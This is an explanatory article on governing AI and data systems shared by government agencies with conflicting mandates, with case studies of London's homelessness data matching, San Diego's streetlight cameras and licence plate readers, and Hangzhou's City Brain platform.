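# Governing one AI system shared by government agencies with conflicting mandates

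## What agencies share, and where their mandates conflict

Government agencies often use the same cameras, databases and software for different legal tasks, and they may also share an AI model. Each agency has its own mandate, meaning the job that legislators gave it and the powers and limits that come with that job. Sharing can save money and help people whose problems involve several agencies. It also lets one agency act on information that people gave to another, and it can make it hard to find anyone accountable when something goes wrong. These issues grow as agencies adopt more software. In 2025, 19 New York City agencies reported 86 tools that use machine learning or prediction in decisions affecting the public, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, according to *AI and the City* (2026), a data story in the urban policy journal Vital City.

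In a hypothetical city, software reads the number plate of every car that passes the cameras at the main junctions. Four public bodies with conflicting mandates use an AI model to search the results together with vehicle registrations, court files and licence records.

The transport department keeps traffic moving and answers to the elected council. It can tolerate a lot of error, because the traffic lights will run just as well if the software misreads a few hundred plates out of 100,000. The police look for suspects and stolen cars, and they answer to an oversight board and, when someone challenges a stop or a search, to judges. Detectives can check many weak leads at a desk with little harm, but an officer who stops the wrong driver at gunpoint can't undo it. The courts decide cases on evidence that both sides can contest. Judges answer to higher courts through appeals, and the criminal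 courts would rather let some guilty people go than convict an innocent one. The licensing office decides who may drive a taxi or run a bar, and applicants can appeal to a tribunal. It can send a hundred unnecessary letters asking for a missing document with little harm, but a wrongful suspension costs a driver his income.

These differences show up in technical settings. The transport department needs a count of cars and could delete the plates within the hour. The police would like to keep them for months in case one matters later. A defence lawyer wants a record of how the software reached its match, so someone has to store that too. The licensing office would like to know about arrests, but an arrest doesn't establish guilt before a court has ruled. Unless somebody builds separate rules for each user, all four will share one retention period and one accuracy setting, which will suit some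 much better than others.

### Data, software, outputs and operator

Agencies can share the data, the model or matching software, the outputs, or the operator (the body that runs the system day to day), and they can share one of these without the others. A London project on rough sleeping, the British term for sleeping on the street, has an example of each. *How London is using data matching to tackle homelessness* (Andrews, 2026) reported that the city had linked homelessness data from 45 organisations. *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (Hunt, Mammo and colleagues, 2025), a formal review of the project's privacy risks, explains how the project works.

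The data come from three existing databases: outreach workers' notes of people they have seen bedding down, councils' records of homelessness applications, and case files from hostels and charities. The matching software, built by the AI company Faculty, compares names, contact details and other fields, so it can find a match despite a typing error or a false name. It joins two records only when it calculates at least an 85% chance that they belong to the same person. The tool produces charts of how groups of people move between council offices, hostels and the street. Councils and charities all see the charts, but nobody can open another organisation's records of a named person. Faculty ran the tool at first, and the plan was for a charity, Homeless Link, to take over in February 2024 under contract to the Greater London Authority (GLA), the mayor's administration.

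Even charts can reveal personal information. During testing, a user found that combining filters could narrow a chart to one or two people. Anyone who already knew one of them could then learn something new, such as that person's sexual orientation. In response, the team showed any figure of five or lower only as "equal to or less than 5".

The mix could be quite different in the imagined city. Each of the four agencies might run the same plate-reading software on its own cameras and never share drivers' records with the others. A flaw in how the software reads a certain style of plate would still appear in all four agencies on the same day.

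### The case for sharing

The plainest argument for sharing is cost, since one camera network is cheaper than four. Residents gain too: a taxi driver who moves house could tell one office instead of several. Sharing also reduces paperwork between agencies. London's boroughs used to have differing data agreements, and charities that worked across the city had to sign one after another. The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) helped to run the homelessness project, and its *Data Sharing Agreement* (2025) replaces some of those agreements with a single text.

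Services can lose sight of people who move between them. Someone may apply to one council for housing, spend a month in a charity's hostel, and then reappear on a street in another borough, leaving each organisation with only part of the record. Rough sleeping was a large problem when the project began. Outreach workers had recorded 3,570 people sleeping rough in London in the last three months of 2022, 21% more than a year earlier (Wray, 2023, *Data tool aims to help London councils tackle rough sleeping*). One user quoted by LOTI (2025) had previously known what happened to clients just after they left the service, but not later. Boroughs also found gaps in their own records and had to rethink some long-held assumptions about their areas, according to LOTI's *Q&A with Homeless Link*. The project's own team gathered these remarks, which concern better knowledge and don't show whether fewer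 people sleep on the street as a result.

The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* argues that AI can take over repetitive tasks and help officials spot improper payments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adds that governments owe people a higher duty of care than companies do, especially in policing, immigration control and welfare. Agencies also have the most to gain from one another's records in those fields.

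### The legal terms

Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must state a specific and legitimate purpose when it collects personal data, and may not then use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose.

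Article 6(4) allows three ways to lawfully use data for a new purpose. The person can consent, or legislators can pass a necessary and proportionate law that permits the new use. Otherwise, the organisation must show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, taking into account the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and any safeguards such as encryption.

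The police in the imagined city might want the transport department's plate records. The link between timing traffic lights and finding suspects is thin, drivers had no real choice about passing the cameras, and some may be arrested as a result. The argument that this use is compatible with the original purpose therefore looks weak, so the police would need a law behind them. Police work itself falls under a separate EU directive, and Germany's Constitutional Court applies its own test to a change of purpose. A single tip is easier to justify. Under Recital 50, an explanatory note to the GDPR reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, an organisation may pass on data about a possible crime in individual cases, unless it has a binding duty of secrecy. That fits a clerk who notices something odd in a file, but is hard to apply to a police login for the whole database.

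The GDPR is much less strict about reuse for research and statistics, which it treats as compatible with the original purpose if safeguards are in place. London's project relies on this rule. The partners limited the purpose to research and statistical analysis, and LOTI states in the agreement that the aim is not to change the support that any specific person receives. If a caseworker began to look up named clients in the joined data, the partners would need another justification. As part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, governments in the Council of the EU have discussed wording that would confirm that reuse for research and statistics needs no separate compatibility test. The GDPR part of the package was still contested in May 2026, according to *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Legance. Britain has meanwhile added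 an Article 8A on compatible reuse to its version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

The controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is responsible for that use. A processor handles the data on a controller's instructions. Bodies that make these decisions together are joint controllers, and Article 26 requires them to agree who does what. In London, the boroughs, the charities and the GLA are joint controllers, while Faculty was a processor. Homeless Link is also a joint controller, even though it works under contract to the GLA, because the role depends on who makes the decisions. Police forces can be controllers alongside councils, as in a London agreement on family support whose impact assessment Barnet Council published.

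Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to uses that nobody approved when it was set up. San Diego's streetlight sensors, which became police cameras, are a well-known case. Creep is hard to catch because each step tends to look reasonable. Before London's tool existed, a manager at LOTI wrote in a blog post quoted by Wray that the team hoped to add more data, possibly from the probation service, health and care services, and evictions. All of these bear on homelessness, and the team stated its hope publicly. Still, probation records would bring people's criminal histories further into a system that charities and housing officers run.

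The pilot's partners also supplied data that the first version never used. Hunt and colleagues list ten kinds, including pregnancy, prison history and domestic violence. The team decided to keep them, partly because planned features would need them and partly because asking again would take at least an hour's conversation with each of about 47 organisations. Nobody has misused the data, but keeping them makes new uses easier. The main check is a promise in the sharing agreement to review the project before any significant change, to make sure its scope has not widened.

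### The problem of many hands

Suppose the police in the imagined city arrest a woman for driving her own car, which she had reported stolen and got back the week before. A clerk had not yet taken the car off the stolen list. The transport department had bought the camera that flagged it, a vendor had written the software, and the operator had chosen its settings. The officer trusted the alert, as he had been trained to. Each of them can truthfully say that the arrest would not have happened without the others.

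So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for a bad result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was dissatisfied with the two usual answers, because blaming whoever is at the top punishes people for things they could not have known about, and blaming the whole organisation excuses every individual in it. He argued instead for judging each person by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known.

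Data protection law has a rougher solution. A person can exercise her rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever they have agreed among themselves. Under Article 82, a controller that shares responsibility for the damage can be liable for all of it and must then recover the other controllers' shares from them. The woman therefore doesn't have to trace the fault, but these rules help her only if somebody broke data protection law, and they do little to get the list corrected.

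The London project has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Each partner handles its own clients' requests to see or correct their data. When the partners drew up their agreement, they had not settled how a correction made at one organisation would reach the shared tool, and they left Homeless Link to work that out. The project itself starts from a problem of divided accountability. Hunt and colleagues observe that no single organisation is fully accountable for ending rough sleeping in a community.

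### When an alert justifies action

Even with a clean list and careful staff, the same alert can be good enough for one agency and far too weak for another. An alert is a notice from the system that a person, plate or record matches something an agency is looking for. Suppose the city's cameras read 100,000 plates, and 50 of them are on a list of flagged vehicles. The software finds 98% of those 50, which makes 49 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,950, which makes about 100 false ones. Only about a third of the alerts are therefore correct. Although the software rarely flags a car wrongly, false alerts outnumber true ones because so few cars are on the list.

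Whether a one-in-three chance justifies doing something depends on what the mistakes cost. Call the chance that the alert is right p, the cost of acting wrongly W, and the cost of wrongly not acting M. Acting does harm only if the alert is false, so its average cost is (1 − p) × W. Doing nothing does harm only if the alert is true, so its average cost is p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, and rearranging gives the rule:

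act only if p > W / (W + M)

A licensing office might want to write to the owner of a flagged taxi. A needless letter is a nuisance, say W = 1, and missing an uninsured taxi is worse, say M = 4. The threshold for sending the letter is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so an alert that is right 33% of the time is good enough. For a police officer considering an armed stop, W might be 9 and M might be 1. The threshold is then 90%, and the same alert falls far short.

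To reach 90% by better software alone, the city would have to cut the false alerts from 100 to five, or from one error in 1,000 cars to roughly one in 20,000. It would be easier to have a person compare the photograph with the plate on the list. If that person rejected 95 of the 100 false alerts and kept all 49 true ones, about 91% of the remaining alerts would be right, just above the target. But p measures only whether the plate is on the list, so raising it would not have helped the woman with the recovered car.

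The values of W and M are judgements, and the rule is only as good as they are. A wrong stop harms the driver, while a missed car thief harms somebody else. A police chief and a civil liberties lawyer would choose different values, and if neither writes them down, whoever sets the software's threshold chooses for them.

Likewise, the London tool's 85% threshold makes sense for someone who thinks a false match is nearly six times as bad as a missed one. Hunt and colleagues report that the software finds 91% of true matches, and they warn that the missing 9% will make some figures too low. A planner studying trends can accept that. An outreach worker trying to learn whether a missing client has turned up elsewhere might prefer a lower threshold, and a benefit fraud investigator should want a higher one.

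### Who decides: a study from Florida

*Collaboration by Mandate* (Cheng, Kim and Sullivan, 2026) examines who chooses the settings and access rules for shared data in American homelessness services. The federal government requires regional networks of service providers to put client records, with the clients' consent, into a shared database called the Homeless Management Information System (HMIS), which a lead agency in each region usually runs. The researchers studied the network around Orlando, which has 47 partner agencies. In August and September 2025 they held one-hour interviews with six people who manage or use the database, asking about the collection, storage, analysis and use of data in turn, and two researchers coded each transcript. The sample was small and recruited by referral, four of the six worked for the lead agency, and no clients or police were interviewed. The study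 is therefore better evidence of how control can arise than of how common it is.

The interviewees were mostly positive about coordination. Common standards let providers see a client's history across services and let the region count each person once. Local data also improved public debate, and one provider described town hall meetings that had moved from quarrels toward solutions.

But the standards were also a means of control. Federal funding depends on the reports, and the lead agency grades each provider's data every quarter. Large organisations had analysts and more say over the standards, while small ones mostly filled in what their funders required. When providers tried to add local information, they often created duplicates and gaps, so the lead agency preferred to keep the common record small, even though this lost detail about whether programmes worked fairly. One provider kept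 using paper forms because it estimated that only one client in ten felt comfortable turning on a computer. Cheng and colleagues suggest a fixed core of required data with approved local additions, and more analytical help for small providers.

Bargaining power also mattered in dealings outside the network. One interviewee said that hospitals have lawyers and can dictate the terms of a data agreement, while the homelessness network has no such leverage. Staff wanted distance from the police. One told the researchers that "we don't want law enforcement looking for people in HMIS". The interviews suggest a practical reason as well as a moral one, because clients who fear that someone will use their information against them may withhold it, which makes the database worse for everybody. But some clients arrive straight from jail or an encounter with an officer, and another staff member described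 "a fine line" between directing them to the right service and protecting them.

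## San Diego: streetlight sensors that became police cameras

San Diego's police came to rely on cameras that the city had bought to study traffic and parking. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on high-tech streetlights, which its Sustainability Department had pitched partly to save energy. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article, recounts this history. It was reposted by PANA, an immigrant group that campaigned against the cameras.

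A General Electric subsidiary supplied the sensor units, which had cameras, microphones and weather sensors. About 3,000 streetlights eventually had cameras. Software inside each unit turned the video into data, such as how many cars had passed or which parking spaces were free. The unit sent that data to an online platform and kept the video for about five days before recording over it. Under the contract, the city owned the raw footage and the company held rights to the processed data.

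This design suited the planners, who needed counts and didn't need to see faces. But the footage was kept for five days, long enough for a detective to request it. Police took well over a year to realise that the lights held cameras. They began using the video in 2018, notably after a deadly shooting at a fried chicken restaurant. Over the next two years they used it in several hundred investigations, including killings, robberies and serious crashes. In 2020 they also searched it for evidence of crimes during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

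This was function creep, because the council had never voted to give the police a camera network. The footage was used against law enforcement at least once, when it helped to convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. Residents asked who could see the video and who had agreed to that. Privacy and civil rights groups joined with technology experts to form the TRUST SD Coalition, and in September 2020 then-mayor Kevin Faulconer had the network switched off.

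### The surveillance ordinance

The council answered those questions in 2022 by adopting the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance. It covers almost any device or software that collects or analyses information that someone could link to a person or group. A department that wants such a tool must go through several steps.

The department first writes an impact report on what the tool does, where it will go and how it could affect people's rights, and a use policy that sets out who may use the tool and for what, how long they may keep the data and who else may see it. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, reviews both and advises the council, which then votes. If the council approves, the department must report every year on how it used the tool and whom it shared data with, along with any complaints, audits and breaches, the cost, and evidence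 that the tool works. The board reviews that report and considers whether the benefits outweigh the costs, whether civil liberties are safe, and whether use should continue, change or stop. The council can then renew its approval or withdraw it.

One weakness is that the department that wants the tool writes the first account of its risks. In the streetlight impact report, the San Diego Police Department (2024) declared that its cameras "safeguard civil liberties and civil rights while fighting crime", a conclusion the board and the council were supposed to reach for themselves. The review is also slow. Departments had a year to put the tools they already owned through it, and in 2023 the council gave them three more, so older tools stayed in use for years before anyone outside the department assessed them.

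### Five hundred police cameras

The police took their own network through the new process. In August 2023, the council approved their use of cameras and license plate readers on 500 streetlights over objections from many of the activists who had fought the earlier network, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). In November, the council approved a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, a streetlight technology company, with the readers coming from another company, Flock Safety. The process included nearly eight months of discussion, according to the mayor's office in City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023).

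A Ubicquia hub on top of the streetlight supplies power and manages the data. It has two video cameras, one facing the road and one behind the pole, and a Flock plate reader plugs into it, according to Kurrant's *San Diego PD's Controversial Smart Streetlight Project*. The reader photographs the backs of passing vehicles. Its software reads the plate, may note the make, model and colour, and stores these with the time and place. Officers can search the records for 30 days, after which the system deletes them unless someone has saved them as evidence. The system also sends an alert when a plate matches a list of wanted vehicles.

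Under police rules, an officer must compare the plate and its state with the alert by eye, then confirm in the FBI's national crime database that the vehicle is still wanted, before acting on the alert. The database check could catch a recovered car that is still on the city's list, but only if somebody has updated the national database.

The city had bought the 2016 sensors to measure traffic and parking, but the rules for the new cameras, as ABC 10 News San Diego listed them, barred police from using them to investigate parking violations or enforce traffic law. The ban protected drivers from mass automatic fines, but it also meant that the streetlight camera network was now only a police tool.

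### The board's advice and the council's vote

In November 2025 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to stop using the plate readers until the police had fixed several problems. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) is mostly about the vendor, Flock. The board concluded that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance. It wanted Flock to state in writing, at least once a year, that it had followed the use policy, had not shared San Diego's data beyond what the police had reported, and had suffered no breach.

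The board asked for a written promise because the city had no practical way to check for itself. Flock stores the plate records on Amazon's servers. The board believed the audit logs probably covered only activity within the police department's part of the system, so they would not show platform-level access. Nobody at the city appeared to be reading the security audits that Flock commissioned, one of which left out the optional privacy criteria.

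Some of the board's other complaints were about the city, which had no paid privacy staff, so police employees without specialist training had to write the reports. Nobody had written down which security tasks belonged to the police and which to the city's IT department. The city's contract with Flock was only an addendum to its contract with Ubicquia, and the board wanted a separate agreement with clear duties. But the board credited the police with working closely with it to improve their report.

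On December 9, 2025, after nearly six hours of comment and debate, the council approved all 54 police surveillance policies, ABC 10 News San Diego reported. Fifty-two passed unanimously. The streetlight camera policy passed 6 to 2 and the plate reader policy 5 to 3. Police Chief Scott Wahl told the meeting that his department had expanded its audits and tightened its rules on sharing data, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025).

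The next day two council leaders asked the police to look at other vendors. In a memo to the mayor and the police chief, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, LaCava and Lee (2025) pointed out that the city had signed with Ubicquia without competitive bids. They wrote that a "significant shift at the federal level" had since made residents worry about the safety of surveillance data, particularly with Flock. The board could only advise, and its advice to stop was not followed this time, but its criticism of the contract had reached the people who could reopen it.

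### What the police figures can show

San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) credits license plate readers with helping in 361 cases that year, which led to 269 arrests and the recovery of 12 guns, 259 stolen vehicles and about $3.2 million in property. The readers helped solve nine of the year's 28 homicides and find four missing people. The department counts a case only if the readers made a significant difference, for instance by identifying the suspect's car. For 2024, it listed 294 cases and 208 arrests in its *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025), and judged that four homicides would have gone unsolved without the readers.

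These counts cover cases in which the readers helped, but they don't show how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. Vehicle theft suspects made up 199 of the 269 arrests in 2025, and owners and patrol officers find many stolen cars without any plate reader. If, purely for illustration, 150 of the 259 cars would have turned up regardless, the readers would account for the other 109, worth about $1.3 million at the same average value. A full year's fee for the 500 units, video cameras included, is about $2 million.

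The drop in crime has the same problem. The police report that vehicle thefts fell by more than 21% in the year they installed the cameras and by another 22% in 2025, but vehicle theft was falling across the United States in both years. If thefts had fallen by 17% in similar cities without new plate readers, San Diego's readers could explain at most about four points of its 21% drop, and other local changes might explain some of those. The department concedes that causation is hard to establish. It did not record basic measures before the launch, such as the average time to resolve a case, so it has no baseline for the new figures.

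The city could have run a better test, because the vendor had not installed all 500 units by the end of 2024 and some neighbourhoods got cameras months before others. If the city had chosen the installation order at random, or at least recorded thefts and solved cases around each site before and after its camera went live, analysts could have compared places with cameras against places still waiting for them. The comparison would have been imperfect, since thieves can drive to the next neighbourhood, but the council would have learned more from it than from a list of successes.

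Officers ran more than 140,000 searches in 2024 and more than 244,000 in 2025, a rise of about 74%, while the number of cases in which the readers helped rose by 23%. There were about 480 searches for each such case in 2024 and 680 in 2025. This ratio measures how often officers looked into people's movements for each case in which the readers helped. It isn't an error rate, because many searches may belong to one investigation and a search that rules out a car is also useful. In its comments on the 2024 figures, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2025) asked the police to explain the number of searches in relation to the arrests and recoveries.

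### Data reaching other agencies

Flock appeals to police partly because departments can share their camera data, so an officer in one town can search plates recorded in many others. This sharing is also the main source of distrust. Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California San Diego and a member of the coalition, called it "a national data-sharing network" in the article that PANA reposted. In 2025 reporters found that police elsewhere in the country had run searches in Flock for immigration officers, and the company acknowledged trial programmes with federal agencies.

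A California law on plate readers, SB 34, already let police share the data with other public agencies in the state. California interprets the law as barring them from sharing it with federal or out-of-state agencies. In 2025 the state attorney general sued El Cajon, a city next to San Diego, for sharing plate data outside California.

San Diego police shared data with eight federal and out-of-state agencies before stopping in May 2025, after guidance from the state's justice department. The police say those cases involved serious crimes such as human trafficking and that none involved immigration. Later that year an officer shared data with an Arizona police department in a domestic violence case despite the ban. A supervisor contacted the officer, who received more training. The San Diego department shared data with 36 agencies within California in 2025, and it requires each to supply a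 case number.

The ordinance helped here mainly by forcing disclosure. The annual report has to list outside sharing, so residents and the board learned of the eight agencies and could press for a clearer ban, which the council added to the use policy in December 2025. The impact report, the board's review and two council votes in 2023 all came before the sharing but did not prevent it, and it stopped because of the state's guidance.

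### What the audits could catch

The police also tightened their internal checks during 2025, partly at the board's request. From July, officers had to enter a case number or other unique reference with each search instead of a vague phrase. A sergeant checks the audit log every week for missing, outdated or badly formatted numbers, and for numbers used by several officers or on several days. In December, Flock added a menu for the type of offence.

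The audits found four suspected violations in more than 244,000 searches in 2025: three invalid search reasons and the Arizona case. The count may be low partly because some violations are hard to detect. The sergeant can spot nonsense in the reason field, but an officer who tracks a former partner's car by entering the number of an open case is much harder to catch, because somebody would have to read the case file and check whether the car was connected to it.

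The search that did most to end the programme came to light in November 2026. The police department's Internal Affairs unit, which investigates misconduct, had used the licence plate readers to track one of the department's own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), the department said the unit had used the readers in six such investigations, each tied to a specific allegation, and that this was an authorised use.

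It is debatable whether this was a law enforcement use. In its annual report, the department had described the readers as a tool for "official law enforcement purposes", such as locating vehicles connected to investigations or finding missing people. But a rule listed by ABC 10 News forbids officers to view video indiscriminately "without investigative or administrative need", and "administrative" could cover personnel cases. Investigating misconduct is a proper job for a police department, and people who worry about police abuse usually want more such investigations. Still, the department was acting partly as an employer, and it followed a woman who was neither its employee nor, as far as the public knew, suspected of anything.

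An audit based on case numbers would probably have passed these searches, because an internal investigation can have a valid case number. The department would have had no reason to report them as violations, since it thought they were allowed. The ordinance let the council set the permitted purposes but left the police to interpret them, and the disagreement came out only when the case became public.

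### The votes of November 2026

Support for the readers had been weakening before the news broke. The council had kept them in its June 2026 budget (Gotta, 2026, *Mayor Gloria to sign City Council-passed budget, despite reservations*), but in October Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for them in 2025, changed his mind, and a council committee voted to end the contract. After the tracking came to light, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert also withdrew their support. Campillo said the episode "calls the entire program into question" and demanded an audit. These three and the three members who had opposed the readers in 2025 made up six of the council's nine members, enough to override a veto.

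Council President Joe LaCava moved the annual review forward from December. Mayor Todd Gloria had championed the plate readers, but three days before the meeting he announced that he would not veto a decision to end the contract. On November 16, after hours of almost unanimous public opposition, the council voted 7-0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police's authority to use the readers.

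It also voted 5-2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight video cameras. Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*, explains that the cameras and plate readers could not be separated within the contract, worth nearly $12 million. Flock was a subcontractor, its readers plugged into Ubicquia's hubs, and the city paid one fee of $4,025 a year per unit for both. Henry Foster III, who had opposed the readers in 2025, therefore moved to put the video cameras to a vote. Campillo and Vivian Moreno voted no, although they had just voted to end the plate readers.

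This was a drawback of the bundled contract that the board had criticised a year earlier. The ordinance treats the cameras and the readers as separate technologies, each with its own use policy and its own vote, so council members could reasonably want one without the other. Under the contract, they had to take both or neither. The city therefore lost ordinary video, which had helped to convict the sheriff's deputy, along with a tool that records the movements of every passing car.

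By noon the next day every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. The police kept the data they had already saved as evidence, and the city began working with Flock to erase the rest. Flock confirmed on November 20 that it had disconnected its services. FlockAware, which makes an app that maps plate readers, reported in *San Diego begins removing Flock cameras* (2026) that Ubicquia had agreed to take the cameras down at no charge and that a council member had announced removal would begin on December 7. The cameras are due to be gone by February 1, 2027, according to Ludy's *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (2026).

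Similar data would still be available without the cameras. Other agencies in the county run their own plate readers, which the vote does not affect. In 2025 the San Diego police paid $54,750 for access to Vigilant, a nationwide plate database. They owned none of its cameras and contributed no records to it. Vigilant's data come from other California police forces and from private firms such as towing companies. Fresno, another Californian city, decided on December 3 to replace Flock's readers with those of a rival, Axon, on the condition that officials present a privacy and accountability policy before switching them on.

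## Hangzhou's City Brain and the misuse of health codes in Zhengzhou

San Diego's council could take a tool away from the police because council members don't work for the police chief. In a Chinese city, the departments that share a system all answer to the same local Communist Party committee. That makes it much easier to join their data, as Hangzhou did with its City Brain platform. It also makes it harder for anyone to refuse an improper request, as bank customers found in Zhengzhou in 2022.

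City Brain began as a way to control traffic lights in Hangzhou, the home of the internet company Alibaba. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business, proposed it in April 2016. The city government led the project with 13 firms, according to Alibaba Cloud. That September the software began to adjust the lights on a main road in Xiaoshan district. By the end of 2018 the platform also served the departments for urban management, health, tourism and the environment, according to Chongqing Daily's *杭州城市大脑 赋予一座城市思考的能力* (2020). By April 2020 it covered 11 areas of city life, including law enforcement, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to support 'city brain' plan with legislation* (2020).

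The city's leaders ordered and announced this expansion, unlike the function creep in San Diego. It still changed the purpose of a lot of data, because departments began using records that other departments had collected for different purposes.

### How the parts fit together

Cameras at junctions and GPS signals from cars and buses supply the traffic data. Software turns the video into numbers, such as car speeds or queue lengths, and detects accidents. Models then use the numbers to calculate how long each light should stay green. Each department has its own applications, and a central hub lets departments request data from one another's systems.

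Lü Gangfeng, deputy director of Hangzhou's data bureau, told Chongqing Daily that City Brain is a hub. The data stay in the departments and districts, and others call them up when they need them. If the tourism, traffic and urban management departments all want a map of the same area, they can fetch it through the hub instead of writing letters to each other. By 2020 the hub connected 760 data systems from more than 50 departments and other bodies and handled over six million requests a day.

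The same newspaper article put the data that City Brain had "gathered" at more than 83.7 billion records, which is hard to reconcile with a hub that stores no data. The city may have copied some data to a central store and left the rest where they were. When records stay with the department that owns them, there is only one copy to correct and the department can cut off access. But a resident gains little from having her file stay on a police server if other departments can read it through the hub, so the rules on who may make which request matter more than where the file is. Officials also have a "digital cockpit", a dashboard of live city indicators on a large screen or a phone, and what they can see depends on their post and rank.

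Hotel check-in shows what the hub can do. To let a guest check in within 30 seconds, the city connected six systems: the hotel's management software, police registration, door locks, card payments, online travel agencies and the hotel's own bookings. The police and the tourism commission had been trying to share guest data since 2015 without success, because they had no agreed way to exchange it. The commission had to count guests by hand, and its figures could be months old.

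In October 2018 the city's party secretary, Zhou Jiangyong, took charge of a hundred-day campaign. Seventeen teams with more than 100 staff from the police, the data bureau and other departments moved to a single site, where nearly 100 engineers from private firms joined them. By December the police and tourism data had been connected. The commission, which had known the occupancy of 148 star-rated hotels, could now follow 9,789 places to stay in real time.

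A tourism office needs the number of guests, not their names, so this use could be harmless if the police share only totals. The way the deadlock ended matters more for other uses, because a police force that refuses to release guest records may be protecting its own authority or protecting the guests, and a campaign led from the top overrides the refusal in either case.

### Who runs City Brain

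The party secretary headed the project's leading group, with six other city leaders as deputies and the heads of all districts and departments as members. The city assigned written tasks to 101 departments and 15 districts and zones, reported on their progress every week, and counted the results in their year-end appraisals. A department head who withheld data would therefore have risked a worse appraisal.

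Hangzhou City Brain Co. runs City Brain day to day. The city's state-owned firms control the company, and private companies and research teams hold shares in it. Chen Weiqiang, a deputy mayor, defended this arrangement in a signed article, arguing that a company can help pay for development and running costs and help the digital economy grow. More than 50 companies had worked on City Brain by the end of 2019.

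### The claims about traffic and ambulances

Chongqing Daily reported that the first trial raised average speeds by 3% to 5%, and by 11% at most. Alibaba Cloud announced simply that speeds had risen by 11%.

Two news outlets report another figure, 15.3%, for different quantities. Chongqing Daily reports that a delay index fell by 15.3% on one elevated road, and by 8.5% on another main road, a year after the city widened the pilot in October 2017. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that average speed rose by 15.3% on roads with 128 controlled junctions. A delay index is usually the time a trip takes divided by the time it would take on an empty road, so if the index falls by 15.3%, the trip takes 0.847 of its former time and the average speed rises by 1/0.847 − 1, or about 18%. One of the two outlets has probably misreported the number.

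Reports also differ on how far Hangzhou fell in national congestion rankings. Chongqing Daily reported a fall from second in 2014 to 34th in 2018. CNN (2019) reported a fall from fifth to 57th, which Alibaba credited to City Brain. China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018) reported a fall from the top three to 48th, citing the city. All three reports show a large improvement, but the ranking also depends on new metro lines, driving restrictions and whether traffic got worse in other cities.

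The ambulance claims are based on tests by the traffic police in Xiaoshan. In an October 2018 field test with no patient, an ambulance drove seven kilometres through 21 sets of traffic lights in about 14 minutes, a trip that normally took nearly half an hour. The police ran more than 60 such tests and reported that emergency vehicles saved seven minutes on average. These savings are quite believable, since the lights turned green for the emergency vehicles. The tests don't show how long cross traffic waited, or how much time would be saved with several emergencies at once.

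None of these figures comes from an outside evaluator. The city could have tested the software fairly at little expense by switching it on and off in alternate weeks and having a university time the same trips. In *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025*, a report for the UN's housing and cities agency, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) present Hangzhou as a model and suggest that a city could one day run on a tenth of the resources it uses now. But the report's lead author, Wang Jian, proposed City Brain, and Hangzhou's own departments contributed to the case studies.

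Academics with no stake in the project have been more interested in its effect on state power. Lin and Wang, in *Urban management in authoritarian China*, argue that Chinese cities use smart city technology to combine information from different sources and so strengthen law enforcement. They are writing about Chinese cities in general, but linking hotel records to a platform the police also use fits their argument well.

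### The legal basis

Hangzhou made most of its rules after the platform was running. In 2019 it issued one standard setting out which institutions take part in City Brain and their responsibilities, and another on the safety of data sharing, according to China Daily. The next year the city's legislature added a City Brain law to its programme. Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to enact legislation on City Brain system* (2020) listed the aims as standardising data sharing and the uses of the platform, and encouraging innovation. The regulation took effect in 2021, as did a provincial law on the digital economy, Zhejiang Provincial People's Congress' *浙江省数字经济促进条例* (2020), which has chapters on data resources and digital government. Hangzhou's plan treated sharing as something to organise and promote, whereas under the GDPR the first question is whether a new use is allowed at all.

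China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is closer to the GDPR in this respect. It binds state bodies as well as companies. Anyone who handles personal data needs a clear and reasonable purpose, and state bodies must also stay within their legal powers and use no more data than their duties require. A department that receives records through a hub must therefore need them for a legal duty of its own. Enforcement against a state body is mostly internal, so the protection depends on its superior's willingness to apply the law. The superior, or a department with data protection duties, can order the body to correct the fault, and the officials responsible can face discipline.

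### Language models in City Brain

Hangzhou launched City Brain 3.0 on March 31, 2025, incorporating DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. China Daily's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) describes several assistants for the public. A virtual police officer, Jingxiao'ai, answers legal questions at any hour and helps people with tasks such as household registration. The healthcare bureau's assistant, Yibao'er, deals with medical insurance. Another, Hanghaomeng, gives advice on sleep disorders and had served 1.8 million users. An internal system that monitors geological surveys had processed 1,743 projects and issued 2,434 risk alerts.

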